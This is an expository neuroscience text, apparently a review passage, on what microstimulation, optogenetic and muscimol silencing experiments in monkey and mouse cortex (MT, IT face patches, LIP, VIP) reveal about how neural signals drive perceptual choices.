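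The classic results may not fully generalize to untrained monkeys. The monkeys in the suppression experiment, for instance, had spent several years judging left against right motion and resisted attempts to teach them to judge up against down. A strong effect of stimulation in such animals shows that a trained brain can use MT's motion signal, but it is weaker evidence that MT has as much influence in a monkey new to the task.

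## Face and object recognition: stimulating inferior temporal cortex

No single physical quantity comparable to motion direction separates faces from everything else. Inferior temporal cortex (IT), in the lower part of the temporal lobe, is the last visual area on the pathway for recognizing objects. Neurons there respond selectively to complex shapes. Those that respond more to faces than to other objects cluster in regions a few millimeters across, called face patches. Like the columns of MT, these patches are suitable targets for an electrode.

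### Biasing judgments toward faces

*Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization* (Afraz, Kiani and Esteky, 2006) used a task much like the random-dot task. Two monkeys saw an image for 54 milliseconds and made a saccade to one of two targets to report whether it showed a face. The images were degraded by varying amounts of visual noise, and at the lowest signal level they were only noise. Some of the non-face images showed bodies from behind, and some of the faces were masks or sculptures, so the monkeys could not do the task just by separating living things from artifacts.

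Before each experiment, the researchers measured how well the neurons near the electrode distinguished faces from other objects. Their index, d′, is the difference between the average responses to the two kinds of image, divided by the typical spread of the responses. They called a site face-selective if d′ exceeded 1, and stimulated 31 such sites and 55 others. The current was 50 microamperes, five times what Salzman, Britten and Newsome had used in MT, but lasted only 50 milliseconds.

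Stimulation significantly increased "face" reports at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites and at only one of the other 55, which had a d′ of 0.94, just under the cutoff. No site produced a significant shift toward "non-face". The equivalent stimulus, measured here as a change in image visibility, was larger at more selective sites and at sites where the neurons up to half a millimeter away along the electrode's path were also face-selective.

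The effect depended on when the current came on. The correlation between a site's selectivity and the shift in choices was 0.64 for pulses 50 to 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, and 0.54 for pulses at 100 to 150 milliseconds. For pulses in the first 50 milliseconds, before IT neurons normally respond to an image, it was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero. If the current had merely distracted the monkeys or drawn their eyes toward the "face" target, the early pulses should probably have had a similar effect.

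Stimulation in IT can also bias judgments of simpler properties. In *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons*, two monkeys judged how glossy a surface was, and nearly all the significant effects of stimulation were horizontal shifts of the psychometric curve. In *Effects of Microstimulation in the Anterior Intraparietal Area during Three-Dimensional Shape Categorization*, stimulation at eight IT sites selective for three-dimensional shape in one monkey shifted choices toward the site's preferred shape by 12 percent on average. The shift had a correlation of 0.88 with the site's selectivity.

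### Effects on objects that are not faces

In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) used larger currents, up to 300 microamperes, and a different task. Two monkeys saw two images in a row and reported whether they were the same or different. According to *Altered Perceptions*, Caltech's account of the work, the monkey almost always answered "different" when the experimenters stimulated a face patch during the second of two identical faces.

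The effect on faces depended on stimulating the center of the patch. The paper's *Reporting Checklist for Nature Neuroscience* gives statistics for 18 sessions. At sites with stronger face selectivity, stimulation reduced accuracy more on identical pairs (a correlation of −0.72) and tended to raise accuracy on different pairs (0.64). We would expect this if the current made the second face look different from the first, but also if the monkeys answered "different" whenever something looked odd.

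Stimulation had no effect on judgments of many other objects, but it did affect some, including apples and cartoon houses. The effect on apples is not very surprising, because round objects weakly excite face-selective neurons. But a few of the affected objects did not activate the stimulated patch at all. Tsao, who led the research, and her colleagues found that these objects did activate the face patch farthest back in the temporal lobe, which is less specialized. They think the face patches belong to a network that handles a much larger class of objects.

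A decoder fitted to the stimulated patch could not have detected those objects, yet adding activity there changed the monkeys' reports about them, which is the reverse of an inert direction. This is consistent with the linear approximation v · s, which does not depend on what the neurons were doing beforehand, but the approximation does not explain why stimulation had no effect on other objects. The effect on objects also may not have come from the face-selective neurons themselves. In 14 sessions with several kinds of object, the effect on apples, citrus fruits, pots and clocks had no significant correlation with the face selectivity of the site, unlike the effect on faces.

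### Suppressing small parts of IT

*Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons* (Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo, 2015) tested whether monkeys need face-selective regions to tell male faces from female ones. Telling faces apart requires more than detecting them, so neurons that are good at detection might not help. Two monkeys saw computer-generated faces to the left or right of the point they were looking at, and answered correctly on about 85 to 95 percent of trials. On half the trials, light suppressed the neurons within about a millimeter of an optical fiber, removing a median of 33 percent of the spikes that images evoked.

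At 17 face-selective sites, the light lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for faces on the opposite side of the visual field, where IT neurons mostly respond. It had no significant effect for faces on the same side, or at 23 less selective sites where it suppressed the neurons equally well. Injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons over a region about 3 millimeters wide, lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. These losses are small, but IT is large, and even removing or cooling much of it usually reduces performance on object tasks by only 10 to 15 percent.

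The monkeys became worse at telling male faces from female ones but did not favor either answer. Suppressing a column in MT, however, biased choices away from its preferred direction. A plausible reason for the difference is that a millimeter of IT contains some neurons that respond more to male faces and others that respond more to female faces, so suppressing them all weakens the signal without biasing it.

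Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo also trained a linear decoder to read gender from each of 16 small regions. The better the decoder performed, the more accuracy the monkeys lost when light suppressed that region (r = −0.6). This is some of the most direct evidence that decodable information in IT accompanies a causal contribution. They favor the hypothesis that each object task draws on the IT neurons with linearly decodable information about it. But face selectivity predicted the loss almost equally well (r = −0.57), since the regions best at detecting faces also tended to carry the most information about gender. The face-selective neurons might therefore act as a gate, letting faces through to later areas that discriminate gender. Settling this would require suppressing differently tuned neurons within the same region.

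The evidence that inferior temporal cortex is necessary is more specific for face detection. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, injecting muscimol into one of a monkey's 12 face patches impaired the monkey's search for faces, even though it could move its eyes freely. The injection did not impair its search for bodies and other objects.

### What a forced choice can hide

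A monkey that answers "face" more often under stimulation may have seen a face, seen something vague that looked slightly more like a face than a non-face, or learned to associate an odd sensation with one of the targets. The equivalent stimulus measures only how far the answers shifted, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, stimulated a patch of IT that prefers bodies while two monkeys sorted noisy images into animals and objects. Stimulation shifted choices toward "animal" in all 31 sessions at the main sites without reducing accuracy, a result resembling that of the face experiment. After the monkeys were trained on other pairs of categories, stimulating the same patch increased "face" choices when the alternatives were faces and objects. It also increased "house" choices in the one monkey tested on houses and objects.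 In all these tasks, the monkeys indicated the favored category with an upward saccade.

To separate the categories from the eye movements, Kumar and colleagues assigned animals, faces, houses and objects to targets in four different directions. Stimulation now increased "animal" choices in one monkey, whose animal target was on the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere, and reduced them in the other, whose animal target was on the same side. When they moved the second monkey's animal target to the opposite side and retrained the monkey, stimulation increased its "animal" choices too.

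A simple preference for targets on the opposite side doesn't explain all the results. When the monkeys chose between animals and houses, stimulation had no effect until the experimenters swapped the two targets. It then favored "animal" in both monkeys, although the animal target was on a different side for each. The effect also disappeared when the experimenters moved the electrode out of the body patch and, in one monkey, when they moved it to a second site inside the patch, a millimeter from the first.

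This objection applies less to the 2006 face experiment. The "face" target was always on the left, but one monkey received current in the left hemisphere and the other in the right, and both chose "face" more often. However, these monkeys only sorted images into faces and non-faces, so it is unknown whether the current would also have increased "house" choices in a task with houses.

Human patients can describe how stimulation changes what they see. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of an epilepsy patient with electrodes over a face-selective region. Stimulation there made him see illusory faces on top of whatever he was looking at, while stimulation of color-selective sites made him see rainbows. Another patient, in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, reported that features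 turned into a cartoon or that one eye "became someone else's". Doctors stimulated three face-selective sites in this patient, but only one produced these effects. Stimulating the other two, about a centimeter away, had no effect he could notice, although a decoder could presumably have used activity at those sites to detect faces.

### Images that monkeys mistake for stimulation

Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, developed a way to get something like a description of what a monkey sees when its IT cortex is stimulated. They made neurons in IT sensitive to light and placed an array of LEDs on the cortex, each of which excited about a cubic millimeter of tissue. They then trained two monkeys to report the stimulation. On every trial, the monkey looked at a picture that changed slightly for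 150 milliseconds. On half the trials, an LED came on during the change. The monkey earned a drink for correctly reporting whether the LED had come on.

The picture changed on every trial, so the monkeys could not use the change to tell whether the LED was on. When the experimenters first introduced these changes, false alarms (reports of stimulation when there was none) rose from 8 to 39 percent in one monkey and from 5 to 38 percent in the other. The monkeys missed real stimulation no more often than before. The most likely explanation is that stimulation looked to them like a change in the picture. They learned to tell the two apart within a day.

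The search for an image that would still fool them began with a generative network, a program that synthesizes realistic images. The network made hundreds of random alterations to each picture. A second program selected the alterations that increased false alarms without increasing misses, and the network produced variants of them for the next round. After about five rounds and 30,000 to 50,000 trials in total, the search yielded an image that Shahbazi and colleagues call a perceptogram.

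Monkeys reported stimulation on 70 percent of trials that showed a perceptogram without any light, compared with roughly 3 to 6 percent for random alterations, even though they lost a drink for each false alarm. The search keeps whichever images score highest, so some of the 70 percent could be luck. But when the researchers reassigned the false alarms at random, the best images scored significantly lower. Repeating the whole search once in each monkey also produced similar images.

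A perceptogram is a picture that serves as an equivalent stimulus. As expected, brighter light produced perceptograms that differed more from the original image. The monkey still makes only a two-choice report, so a perceptogram may fool it without matching its experience in every respect. However, a perceptogram limits the possible experiences far more than an answer of "face" or "non-face" does.

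Perceptograms from the same site had no obvious element in common, although they should have shared one if exciting the site always added the same feature to what the monkey saw. An object-recognition program found new objects in some of them, but these objects overlapped no more within a site than between sites. What the monkey saw during stimulation depended heavily on the picture it was viewing, so v · s is a poor approximation here. The program rated only 3 of 20 perceptograms as natural images. Shahbazi and colleagues infer that the light usually pushed neural activity off its natural manifold, though they could not record the activity to check.

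In a follow-up with recordings, *Perceptography of face neurons*, Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) electrically stimulated the middle face patch. Faces emerged in the resulting perceptograms whether the original picture showed a face or an object, but only on the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere. Stimulation elsewhere in IT distorted the whole image and did not add faces to objects. So the preferred feature may reappear in perception when the stimulated neurons share a strong preference, while the effects of stimulating a mixed group are harder to predict.

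Monkeys are worst at detecting stimulation of IT when the screen is blank. *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* (Karami, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) considers two explanations. IT may damp the stimulation when it is otherwise quiet, or the neurons may fire too weakly for later areas to register it. Recordings from one monkey showed that light increased firing by similar amounts with and without an image, which counts against damping. An analysis that classified trials as stimulated or not correctly identified 74 percent of the stimulated trials with a blank screen and 92 percent with images. Karami and colleagues conclude that later areas apply a threshold, which stimulation alone often fails to reach. This threshold is inferred, because the monkey viewed the screen passively and did not report whether it detected the stimulation.

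### Choosing sites with a model

Mehrer and colleagues used an artificial neural network to predict which sites and images would give the largest effects, because IT has no simple map like MT's. The network is topographic, meaning its units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. It was trained both to represent images and to make nearby units respond similarly, which produced patches selective for categories such as faces.

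Simulated current changes the activity of a unit at distance d from the electrode by

Δr(d) = min(r₀ + γf, r_max) · exp(−d / λ(I))

where r₀ is a baseline rate of 30 spikes per second, f is the pulse frequency and γ converts frequency into firing. The cap r_max, 200 spikes per second, prevents impossible rates. The effect fades with distance over a length λ, which grows with the current I. The network then processes the altered activity, and its choice depends on which of two alternatives the resulting representation resembles more.

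To link the model to a particular monkey, Mehrer and colleagues presented the same 4,000 images to both and recorded from electrode arrays in the monkey's IT. They moved a simulated array around the model's sheet until the responses at its 64 sites matched those at the real electrodes as closely as possible. Each electrode then had a counterpart in the model, where the researchers could test stimulation before using it on the animal.

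The experimenters also tailored the images to each candidate site, using a generative network to make sequences of seven images designed to gradually raise that site's activity without changing activity at the other sites. The monkey saw an image from the sequence and chose whether it looked more like the first or the last. If the brain uses the site's activity for this judgment, applying current there should bias the choice toward whichever of these two images excites the site more. The experimenters tested the pairs of site and sequence for which the model predicted the largest bias.

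| | Monkeys | Correlation of predicted and measured shifts | Average shift in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 2 | 0.58 (p = 0.024) and 0.53 (p = 0.019) | Not significantly above zero |
| Experiment 2, with more candidate sites | 1 | 0.09 (p = 0.8) | Significant (p = 0.043, Cohen's d = 0.67) |

In experiment 1, the model predicted which pairs would have larger effects, but stimulation did not reliably move choices in the intended direction overall. In experiment 2, stimulation did move choices in that direction, but the model no longer predicted the differences between pairs. The second monkey could not take part because its electrode signals had deteriorated. The correlation in experiment 2 was 0.09 with a p-value of 0.8, which implies a sample of roughly ten pairs, too few to rule out a correlation as high as in experiment 1.

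Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the experiments weakens their case, and that they could not stimulate randomly chosen sites with randomly chosen images for comparison. Without that baseline, the shift in experiment 2 shows that stimulating IT can bias a difficult visual judgment, but it does not show that the model was needed to find the right sites. The correlations in experiment 1 are better evidence for the model, and they would be more convincing if a larger experiment with stable electrodes reproduced them and also found a clear shift in behavior.

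## Choice signals in parietal cortex: stimulation and silencing compared

MT and IT carry information about what a monkey sees. In the random-dot task, the monkey must also turn what it sees into a choice between two eye movements. Activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) predicts this choice much better than activity in MT, and neuroscientists have long argued about whether LIP helps make the choice. Stimulating LIP and silencing it have led to different conclusions, partly because they test different things.

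### Why LIP activity looked like accumulating evidence

Many LIP neurons fire when something appears at a particular place in the visual field, called the neuron's response field, and also when the monkey plans to look there. To find these neurons, experimenters flash a target, make the monkey wait before it looks at the remembered location, and pick out the neurons that keep firing during the wait.

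In the random-dot task, experimenters put one of the two choice targets in the response field and the dots somewhere else. The neurons' firing ramps up when the motion favors the target in the response field and down when it favors the other one. This looked like a running total of the evidence because the ramp is steeper when the motion is stronger, and because firing reaches about the same level just before the monkey looks at the target, whatever the strength of the motion (Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen, 2006, *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*).

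MT neurons, by contrast, respond to the current motion. This suggested that LIP adds up MT's signal over time and that the monkey commits to a choice when the total reaches a bound. This would explain why monkeys are more accurate when they watch for longer, and both faster and more accurate when the motion is strong. But LIP activity would ramp up in the same way if another area added up the signal and sent LIP the total.

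### Stimulation as a head start

Hanks and colleagues stimulated 24 sites in LIP, 12 in each of two monkeys. On a random half of the trials, they applied a current of 10 to 20 microamperes from the onset of the motion until the monkey answered, which it could do at any time. The current biased choices toward the target in the response field. This bias was small but statistically reliable, equivalent to a change in motion coherence of 2.1 percent in one monkey and 1.0 percent in the other.

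Reaction times changed more. In the first monkey, choices of the target in the response field sped up as if coherence had increased by 4.3 percent, and choices of the other target slowed by the equivalent of 7.7 percent. The figures for the second monkey were 1.7 and 1.6 percent. Choices of the other target slowed at 23 of the 24 sites.

Hanks and colleagues mixed in trials with a single target and no decision to make, to test whether the current had simply made some eye movements easier to start. The current never triggered an eye movement on these trials, and it changed reaction times by less than 2 milliseconds on average, too little to distinguish from zero.

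In the same task, among sites with similar effects on reaction time, stimulating MT shifted choices by the equivalent of 11.1 percent coherence, while stimulating LIP shifted them by only 1.6 percent. Hanks and colleagues explain this difference with a model in which a noisy total of evidence starts at zero and drifts until it reaches +B for one choice or −B for the other. Stimulation could add to the evidence arriving at each moment, which changes the drift, or add a fixed amount A to the total, which acts as a head start.

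They fitted this model to data from the first monkey. Current in MT acted like 9.3 percent extra coherence at each moment, with no head start. Current in LIP acted like a head start of 16.9 percent of the distance to the bound, with no reliable change in the momentary evidence. When the dots have no net motion, the chance of reaching +B first is

(B + A) / 2B

so a head start of this size raises the share of choices for the favored target from 50 to about 58 percent. Strong motion usually overrides the head start and the choice stays the same, but the total still has less far to go to one bound and farther to the other, so the reaction times change anyway.

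We would expect these results if LIP carries the running total and MT supplies the evidence. They are less conclusive about where the total is computed, because current can spread along axons to connected areas.

The same kind of model can describe the effects of silencing. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports the effects of injecting muscimol into the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. The injections acted like a 32 percent increase in the bound for choices toward the affected side. Choices and reaction times changed as expected if the colliculus helps detect that the total has reached the bound.

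### Silencing MT and LIP in the same monkeys

The strongest challenge to LIP's role came from Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. They first recorded from LIP and MT in two monkeys that judged the direction of motion. LIP neurons ramped as expected and had a mean choice probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 in MT. The two figures are not quite comparable because, according to the paper's methods, the MT figure comes from spikes during the motion, while the LIP figure comes from a 400-millisecond window ending shortly before the eye movement, when the monkey may already have decided.

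Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol where they had found the most neurons of the expected kind. The total dose was 40 to 80 micrograms, at the very high end of the range used in earlier experiments, and they estimate that it silenced neurons within a radius of at least 2.5 millimeters. In every session, they used an electrode array about a millimeter away to confirm that the neurons had gone quiet.

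Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 percent over six sessions. Sensitivity recovered when Katz and colleagues moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, so the drug had not just made the monkeys drowsy. Silencing LIP, over 21 sessions with one choice target in the affected part of the visual field, reduced sensitivity by only 3.7 percent (p = 0.16) and shifted the midpoint of the psychometric curve by −0.4 percent (p = 0.93). Results were similar when they injected saline, lowered the electrodes without injecting anything, or compared pairs of ordinary sessions.

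The injections in LIP did affect a free-choice task, in which the monkeys saw two targets flash, waited, and then looked at whichever remembered location they liked. After muscimol, they chose the target on the side opposite the injection about 9 percent less often, averaged over 34 sessions, and their eye movements to that side landed 0.36 degrees farther from the target. Other laboratories have found the same bias, and *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that the bias depends largely on whether the animal responds with its eyes or its hand.

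Another part of the brain might have taken over from the silenced neurons. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways:

- They tracked accuracy through each session and, in 13 of the 21 sessions, also while the drug was still going in. They found no early dip followed by a recovery.
- They compared early and late sessions and found no trend that they could attribute to the drug.
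- The opposite hemisphere might have stepped in, as it can in mice after one-sided silencing of frontal motor cortex. In six more sessions, they put both choice targets in the part of the visual field that the silenced LIP covers. Performance again showed no clear change.

Katz and colleagues also estimated how much weight the monkeys gave to each of seven successive pulses of motion. If LIP stores the running total of evidence, silencing it might make the monkeys forget early pulses and rely more on the last ones. The weights did not change in this way. They conclude that LIP's decision signals are not critical for this judgment, and may reflect feedback from other areas or the monkeys' extensive training. They do not rule out that LIP contributes alongside other areas that can support the judgment without it.

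### Deficits that appear and then fade

Katz and colleagues had put a choice target in the part of the visual field affected by silencing LIP, and they noted that putting the motion there instead might reveal more about the area. Zhou and Freedman tried both arrangements in 2019 and found that silencing impaired decisions more when the stimulus was in the affected part than when the targets were. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* summarizes the group's conclusion that LIP plays a causal role in evaluating the relevant stimulus, beyond planning the response. The group had already found that LIP activity reflected a stimulus's category when monkeys answered with their hands.

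Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, kept the usual arrangement but silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier studies. They first mapped where neurons fired persistently during the memory task, which was along 6 to 10 millimeters of the fold, and then made several injections to cover this region. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus had made the neurons sensitive to clozapine, a drug the experimenters injected under the skin. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

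At first, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they chose correctly on about 60 percent of trials when that target was correct, and on 80 to 100 percent when the other target was correct. The bias faded during the session and had nearly disappeared by trial 500. It also grew weaker from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol. The fourth monkey showed no such trend, but its dose varied between sessions and strongly affected the size of the bias.

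The neurons stayed silent throughout each session, and at the end of the experiment two of the monkeys still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side. So the brain had compensated in the trained task, but the deficit persisted in the treat test. This compensation was slower than the compensation Fetsch and colleagues found within single trials after suppressing MT.

Jeurissen and colleagues do not know which areas take over, but brain imaging suggests some candidates. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes two studies that scanned monkeys after silencing LIP on one side. In one, activity rose in frontal, parietal and temporal areas of both hemispheres on trials when the monkey chose the affected side despite its bias. In the other, activity quickly rose in connected areas of both hemispheres, most strongly in the frontal eye field, which also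 helps direct eye movements.

Compensation is a less certain explanation for the null result of Katz and colleagues. Their sessions had a median length of 409 trials, which covered the period when the later study found a bias, yet performance showed no early dip. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections in the 2016 experiment spared enough neurons to weaken the bias and speed up compensation. They also suspect that the conspicuous moving patches in that experiment discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time, but Katz and colleagues also found no impairment in a few sessions with ordinary dots. Comparing small and large injections in the same monkeys would be a more direct test.

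Silencing LIP shifted choices but had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the shift to a change in how likely or how valuable one option seems, which fits well with the head start that Hanks and colleagues inferred. Stimulating LIP biases choices toward the target on the opposite side, and silencing it biases them away from that target, at least for a while. Neither result shows that LIP accumulates evidence, because an area that only gives a target some priority could produce the same bias.

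Silencing is also a poor substitute for shifting activity along the choice direction. Muscimol suppresses all the neurons it reaches, whichever target they favor, and its effects last for hours, which gives the rest of the brain time to adjust. It resembles a shift along the choice direction only because neurons in one hemisphere tend to favor targets on the opposite side.

### Strong choice signals in area VIP

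Another parietal area, the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), is a clearer example of an area whose choice signal may have no effect on the choice. Its neurons respond when a monkey moves through space. In the heading task, a monkey sits on a platform that moves forward and slightly to one side, or watches moving dots that simulate this movement, and reports whether it was heading left or right of straight ahead. Neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), next to MT, carry similar signals.

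*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed recordings of 129 neurons in MSTd and 88 in VIP. Neurons in the two areas were about equally good at distinguishing headings, but those in VIP predicted the monkeys' choices considerably better. Yet silencing MSTd with muscimol substantially impaired heading judgments, whereas Chen, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2016) found no significant change after injecting it into VIP. Because the VIP recordings and injections had used different animals, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues took another monkey and silenced VIP sites whose neurons were known to predict choices well, with a similar result.

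Microstimulation results agree with those from silencing. The review *Vestibular System and Self-Motion* reports that stimulating MSTd biased judgments of heading from visual motion, while Yu and Gu found no such effect in VIP. Microstimulation can miss a real contribution if neighboring neurons prefer opposite headings and their effects cancel. Still, silencing and microstimulation have different weaknesses, and neither has shown that VIP contributes to these judgments.

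If VIP doesn't drive the choice, its choice signal may come from areas that do. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* separates stimulus-dependent from choice-dependent activity in individual MSTd and VIP neurons. According to the paper, choice probabilities may arise from top-down signals rather than from the neuron's effect on the decision.

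### How a neuron can predict choices without influencing them

A top-down signal is one explanation, but correlated noise is enough by itself. Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived the relation between choice probability, the readout and the noise that neurons share. It is simplest to start with the choice correlation, which is the correlation between neuron k's firing rate and the sum on which the decision depends, when the stimulus stays the same. With readout weights v and noise covariance Σ, it is

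C_k = (Σv)_k / (σ_k √(vᵀΣv))

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the neuron's rate. The square root is the standard deviation of the decision sum. The numerator, (Σv)_k, is the neuron's covariance with that sum. It contains one term for the neuron's own weight, σ_k² v_k, and one for every other neuron: the other neuron's weight times its covariance with neuron k. If v_k is zero, only the first of these terms disappears.

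For Gaussian noise and an unbiased criterion, the choice probability follows from the choice correlation:

CP_k = ½ + (2/π) arctan(C_k / √(2 − C_k²))

In the earlier two-neuron example with readout (0, 1), the first neuron's choice correlation is 0.8, which gives its choice probability of 0.88. For the averages that Katz and colleagues measured, the formula gives a choice correlation of about 0.44 for LIP and 0.09 for MT. Neither number shows how much of the correlation comes from the neurons' own weights.

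The formula also works in reverse. Given the choice correlations and the full noise covariance, we can solve for the readout, up to a scale factor:

v ∝ Σ⁻¹ S C

Here C lists the choice correlations, and S is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' standard deviations. In the example, C = (0.8, 1), and the calculation returns the correct readout, (0, 1). The original derivation assumed that animals choose both answers equally often. *A note on choice and detect probabilities* (Haefner, 2015) later extended the theory to animals that favor one answer.

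In practice, the covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate, because the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the relevant neurons may be spread over several areas. If the experimenter leaves some of them out, the estimated weights on recorded neurons that correlate with them will include their influence. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, simulated neurons in MSTd with an unusual pattern of choice probabilities. Either correlated noise or a readout that favored certain neurons could produce this pattern.

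Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues therefore look for something easier to measure than the readout of each neuron. If the brain weights all neurons optimally, the formula for the choice correlation simplifies to

C_k = ϑ / ϑ_k

where ϑ is the animal's threshold and ϑ_k is the threshold of an observer who has only neuron k. A neuron with a threshold ten times the animal's should have a choice correlation of 0.1. MSTd neurons matched this prediction fairly well: the slope relating measured to predicted values was 1.11 when the platform moved and 1.24 when the monkey only saw motion, neither reliably different from 1. For VIP the slopes were 2.37 and 1.98. VIP neurons therefore predict choices about twice as well as they should under an optimal readout.

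### What silencing can and cannot reveal about weights

To see what this implies for VIP, suppose that two areas, X and Y, each provide an estimate of the heading, and that the brain adds them with weights a and 1 − a. The threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of the combined estimate, whose variance is

a² ε_XX + 2a(1 − a) ε_XY + (1 − a)² ε_YY

Here ε_XX and ε_YY are the variances of the two estimates, and ε_XY is their covariance. Silencing X leaves only Y's estimate. Like Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, we assume that the brain then gives Y all the weight, so that the brain's estimates remain correct on average. The variance after silencing is ε_YY, which does not depend on a. The table shows the case where X is the noisier area, with ε_XX = 2 and ε_YY = 1.

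| Weight on X | Covariance of X and Y | Threshold before silencing X | Threshold after silencing X | Correlation of X's estimate with the combined one | Effect of a one-unit push on X's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Only the push directly reveals how much weight the brain gives X. Silencing X has no effect on the threshold in two of these cases, one where the brain ignores X and one where it gives X two thirds of the weight, twice the best value. In the second case, Y alone performs just as well as the poorly weighted pair. The correlations don't track the weight reliably either, since X predicts the choice better when the brain ignores it but the areas share noise (0.71) than when the brain gives it the best possible weight (0.58).

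Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the real data. Depending on how noise correlates within and between the two areas, the results are consistent with the brain giving VIP either too little weight or too much. They propose distinguishing these possibilities by measuring choice correlations in one area while silencing the other. The microstimulation results already favor too little weight, since stimulating VIP should bias judgments strongly if the brain relies on it too much. This argument holds only if the current shifted VIP's estimate of heading, which is hard to confirm without recordings.

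### Choice signals that survive silencing

Silencing can also show what a choice signal depends on, if the experimenter keeps recording after the neurons stop firing. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, using the local field potential, a voltage that an electrode picks up from many cells. Much of this voltage reflects input to the area, so it persists after muscimol stops local spikes. The researchers reanalyzed 14 sessions from four monkeys. Two monkeys had judged motion while experimenters recorded from MT and silenced it, and the other two had judged shapes during the same procedure in V4, another visual area.

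Before the injections, the strength of fast voltage fluctuations predicted the monkeys' choices slightly better than chance. In the high-gamma band (70 to 150 Hz), the mean choice probability was 0.521, and it fell to 0.501 once the neurons were silent. In the low-gamma band (30 to 70 Hz), it was 0.526 before the injections and 0.521 after. Hou and colleagues conclude that the high-gamma signal is consistent with a causal contribution to the choice, and that the low-gamma signal is not causal.

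The second conclusion is stronger than the first. Silent neurons cannot influence the choice, so a choice signal that remains must come from elsewhere, either as feedback or as noise shared with other areas. But high-gamma activity closely follows local spikes, so its choice signal would disappear whether the spikes drove the choice or only reflected feedback from it. The effects are also very small. A decoder could still identify the stimulus from the high-gamma signals about as well as before in V4, but its accuracy in MT fell from 57 to 52 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant in so few sessions.

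Even before the stimulus appeared, the relation between slower fluctuations (5 to 30 cycles per second) and the upcoming choice depended on whether the monkey had been rewarded on the previous trial. After silencing, this was true in all four monkeys. A decoder that predicts choices from such activity may rely partly on signals related to the animal's recent history.

### Comparing decoding and silencing across mouse cortex

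The studies of LIP and VIP each compare two areas. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) compared areas across the whole upper surface of the mouse's cortex. Mice saw a striped pattern on the left, the right, both sides or neither. They turned a wheel toward the pattern with higher contrast, or held it still if no pattern appeared. The researchers imaged activity across the surface and tested what a decoder could predict from activity at each location, holding everything else about the trial constant.

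Activity in visual cortex, and slightly later in a frontal area called MOs, indicated whether a pattern was present on the opposite side. Shortly before a movement, activity almost everywhere indicated whether the mouse would turn the wheel at all. This activity was strongest in motor and touch cortex. No imaged region predicted whether the mouse would turn left or right, and in separate electrode recordings only about 2 percent of neurons in MOs did so before the movement.

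Zatka-Haas and colleagues then silenced 52 sites, one at a time, by shining a laser through the skull to excite inhibitory neurons. They silenced each site on only about 1.4 percent of trials, in random order, so the mice had little chance to learn to compensate. When the patterns on both sides had equal contrast, silencing visual cortex reduced choices of the opposite side by 35 percent, and silencing MOs by 22 percent. Across sites, the bias caused by silencing a site closely followed how well activity there had indicated the presence of a pattern.

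The signal for moving at all had no such relation to the effects of silencing. Silencing motor cortex, where this signal was strong, did not make mice more likely to hold the wheel still, even at nearly three times the usual laser power. It only reduced the wheel's peak speed by about a fifth. A decoder using motor cortex activity would therefore have predicted very accurately whether the mouse was about to move, even though silencing the area barely affected that decision. The signal may be a copy of a command from elsewhere, or it may control details of the movement that the cameras missed, such as the position of the paws.

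Brief laser pulses in visual cortex stopped having an effect about 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, and those in MOs after about 174 milliseconds. Each area's neurons carried the most information about the pattern at around these times.

Zatka-Haas and colleagues also fitted a readout to the recordings. Their model computes the evidence for turning left or right as a weighted sum of activity in the visual and frontal areas of both hemispheres. They fitted the weights to ordinary trials, without any silencing data. Activity in visual cortex on one side favored choosing the opposite side and counted against choosing the same side. Activity in MOs on one side favored turning in either direction, but more strongly toward the opposite side.

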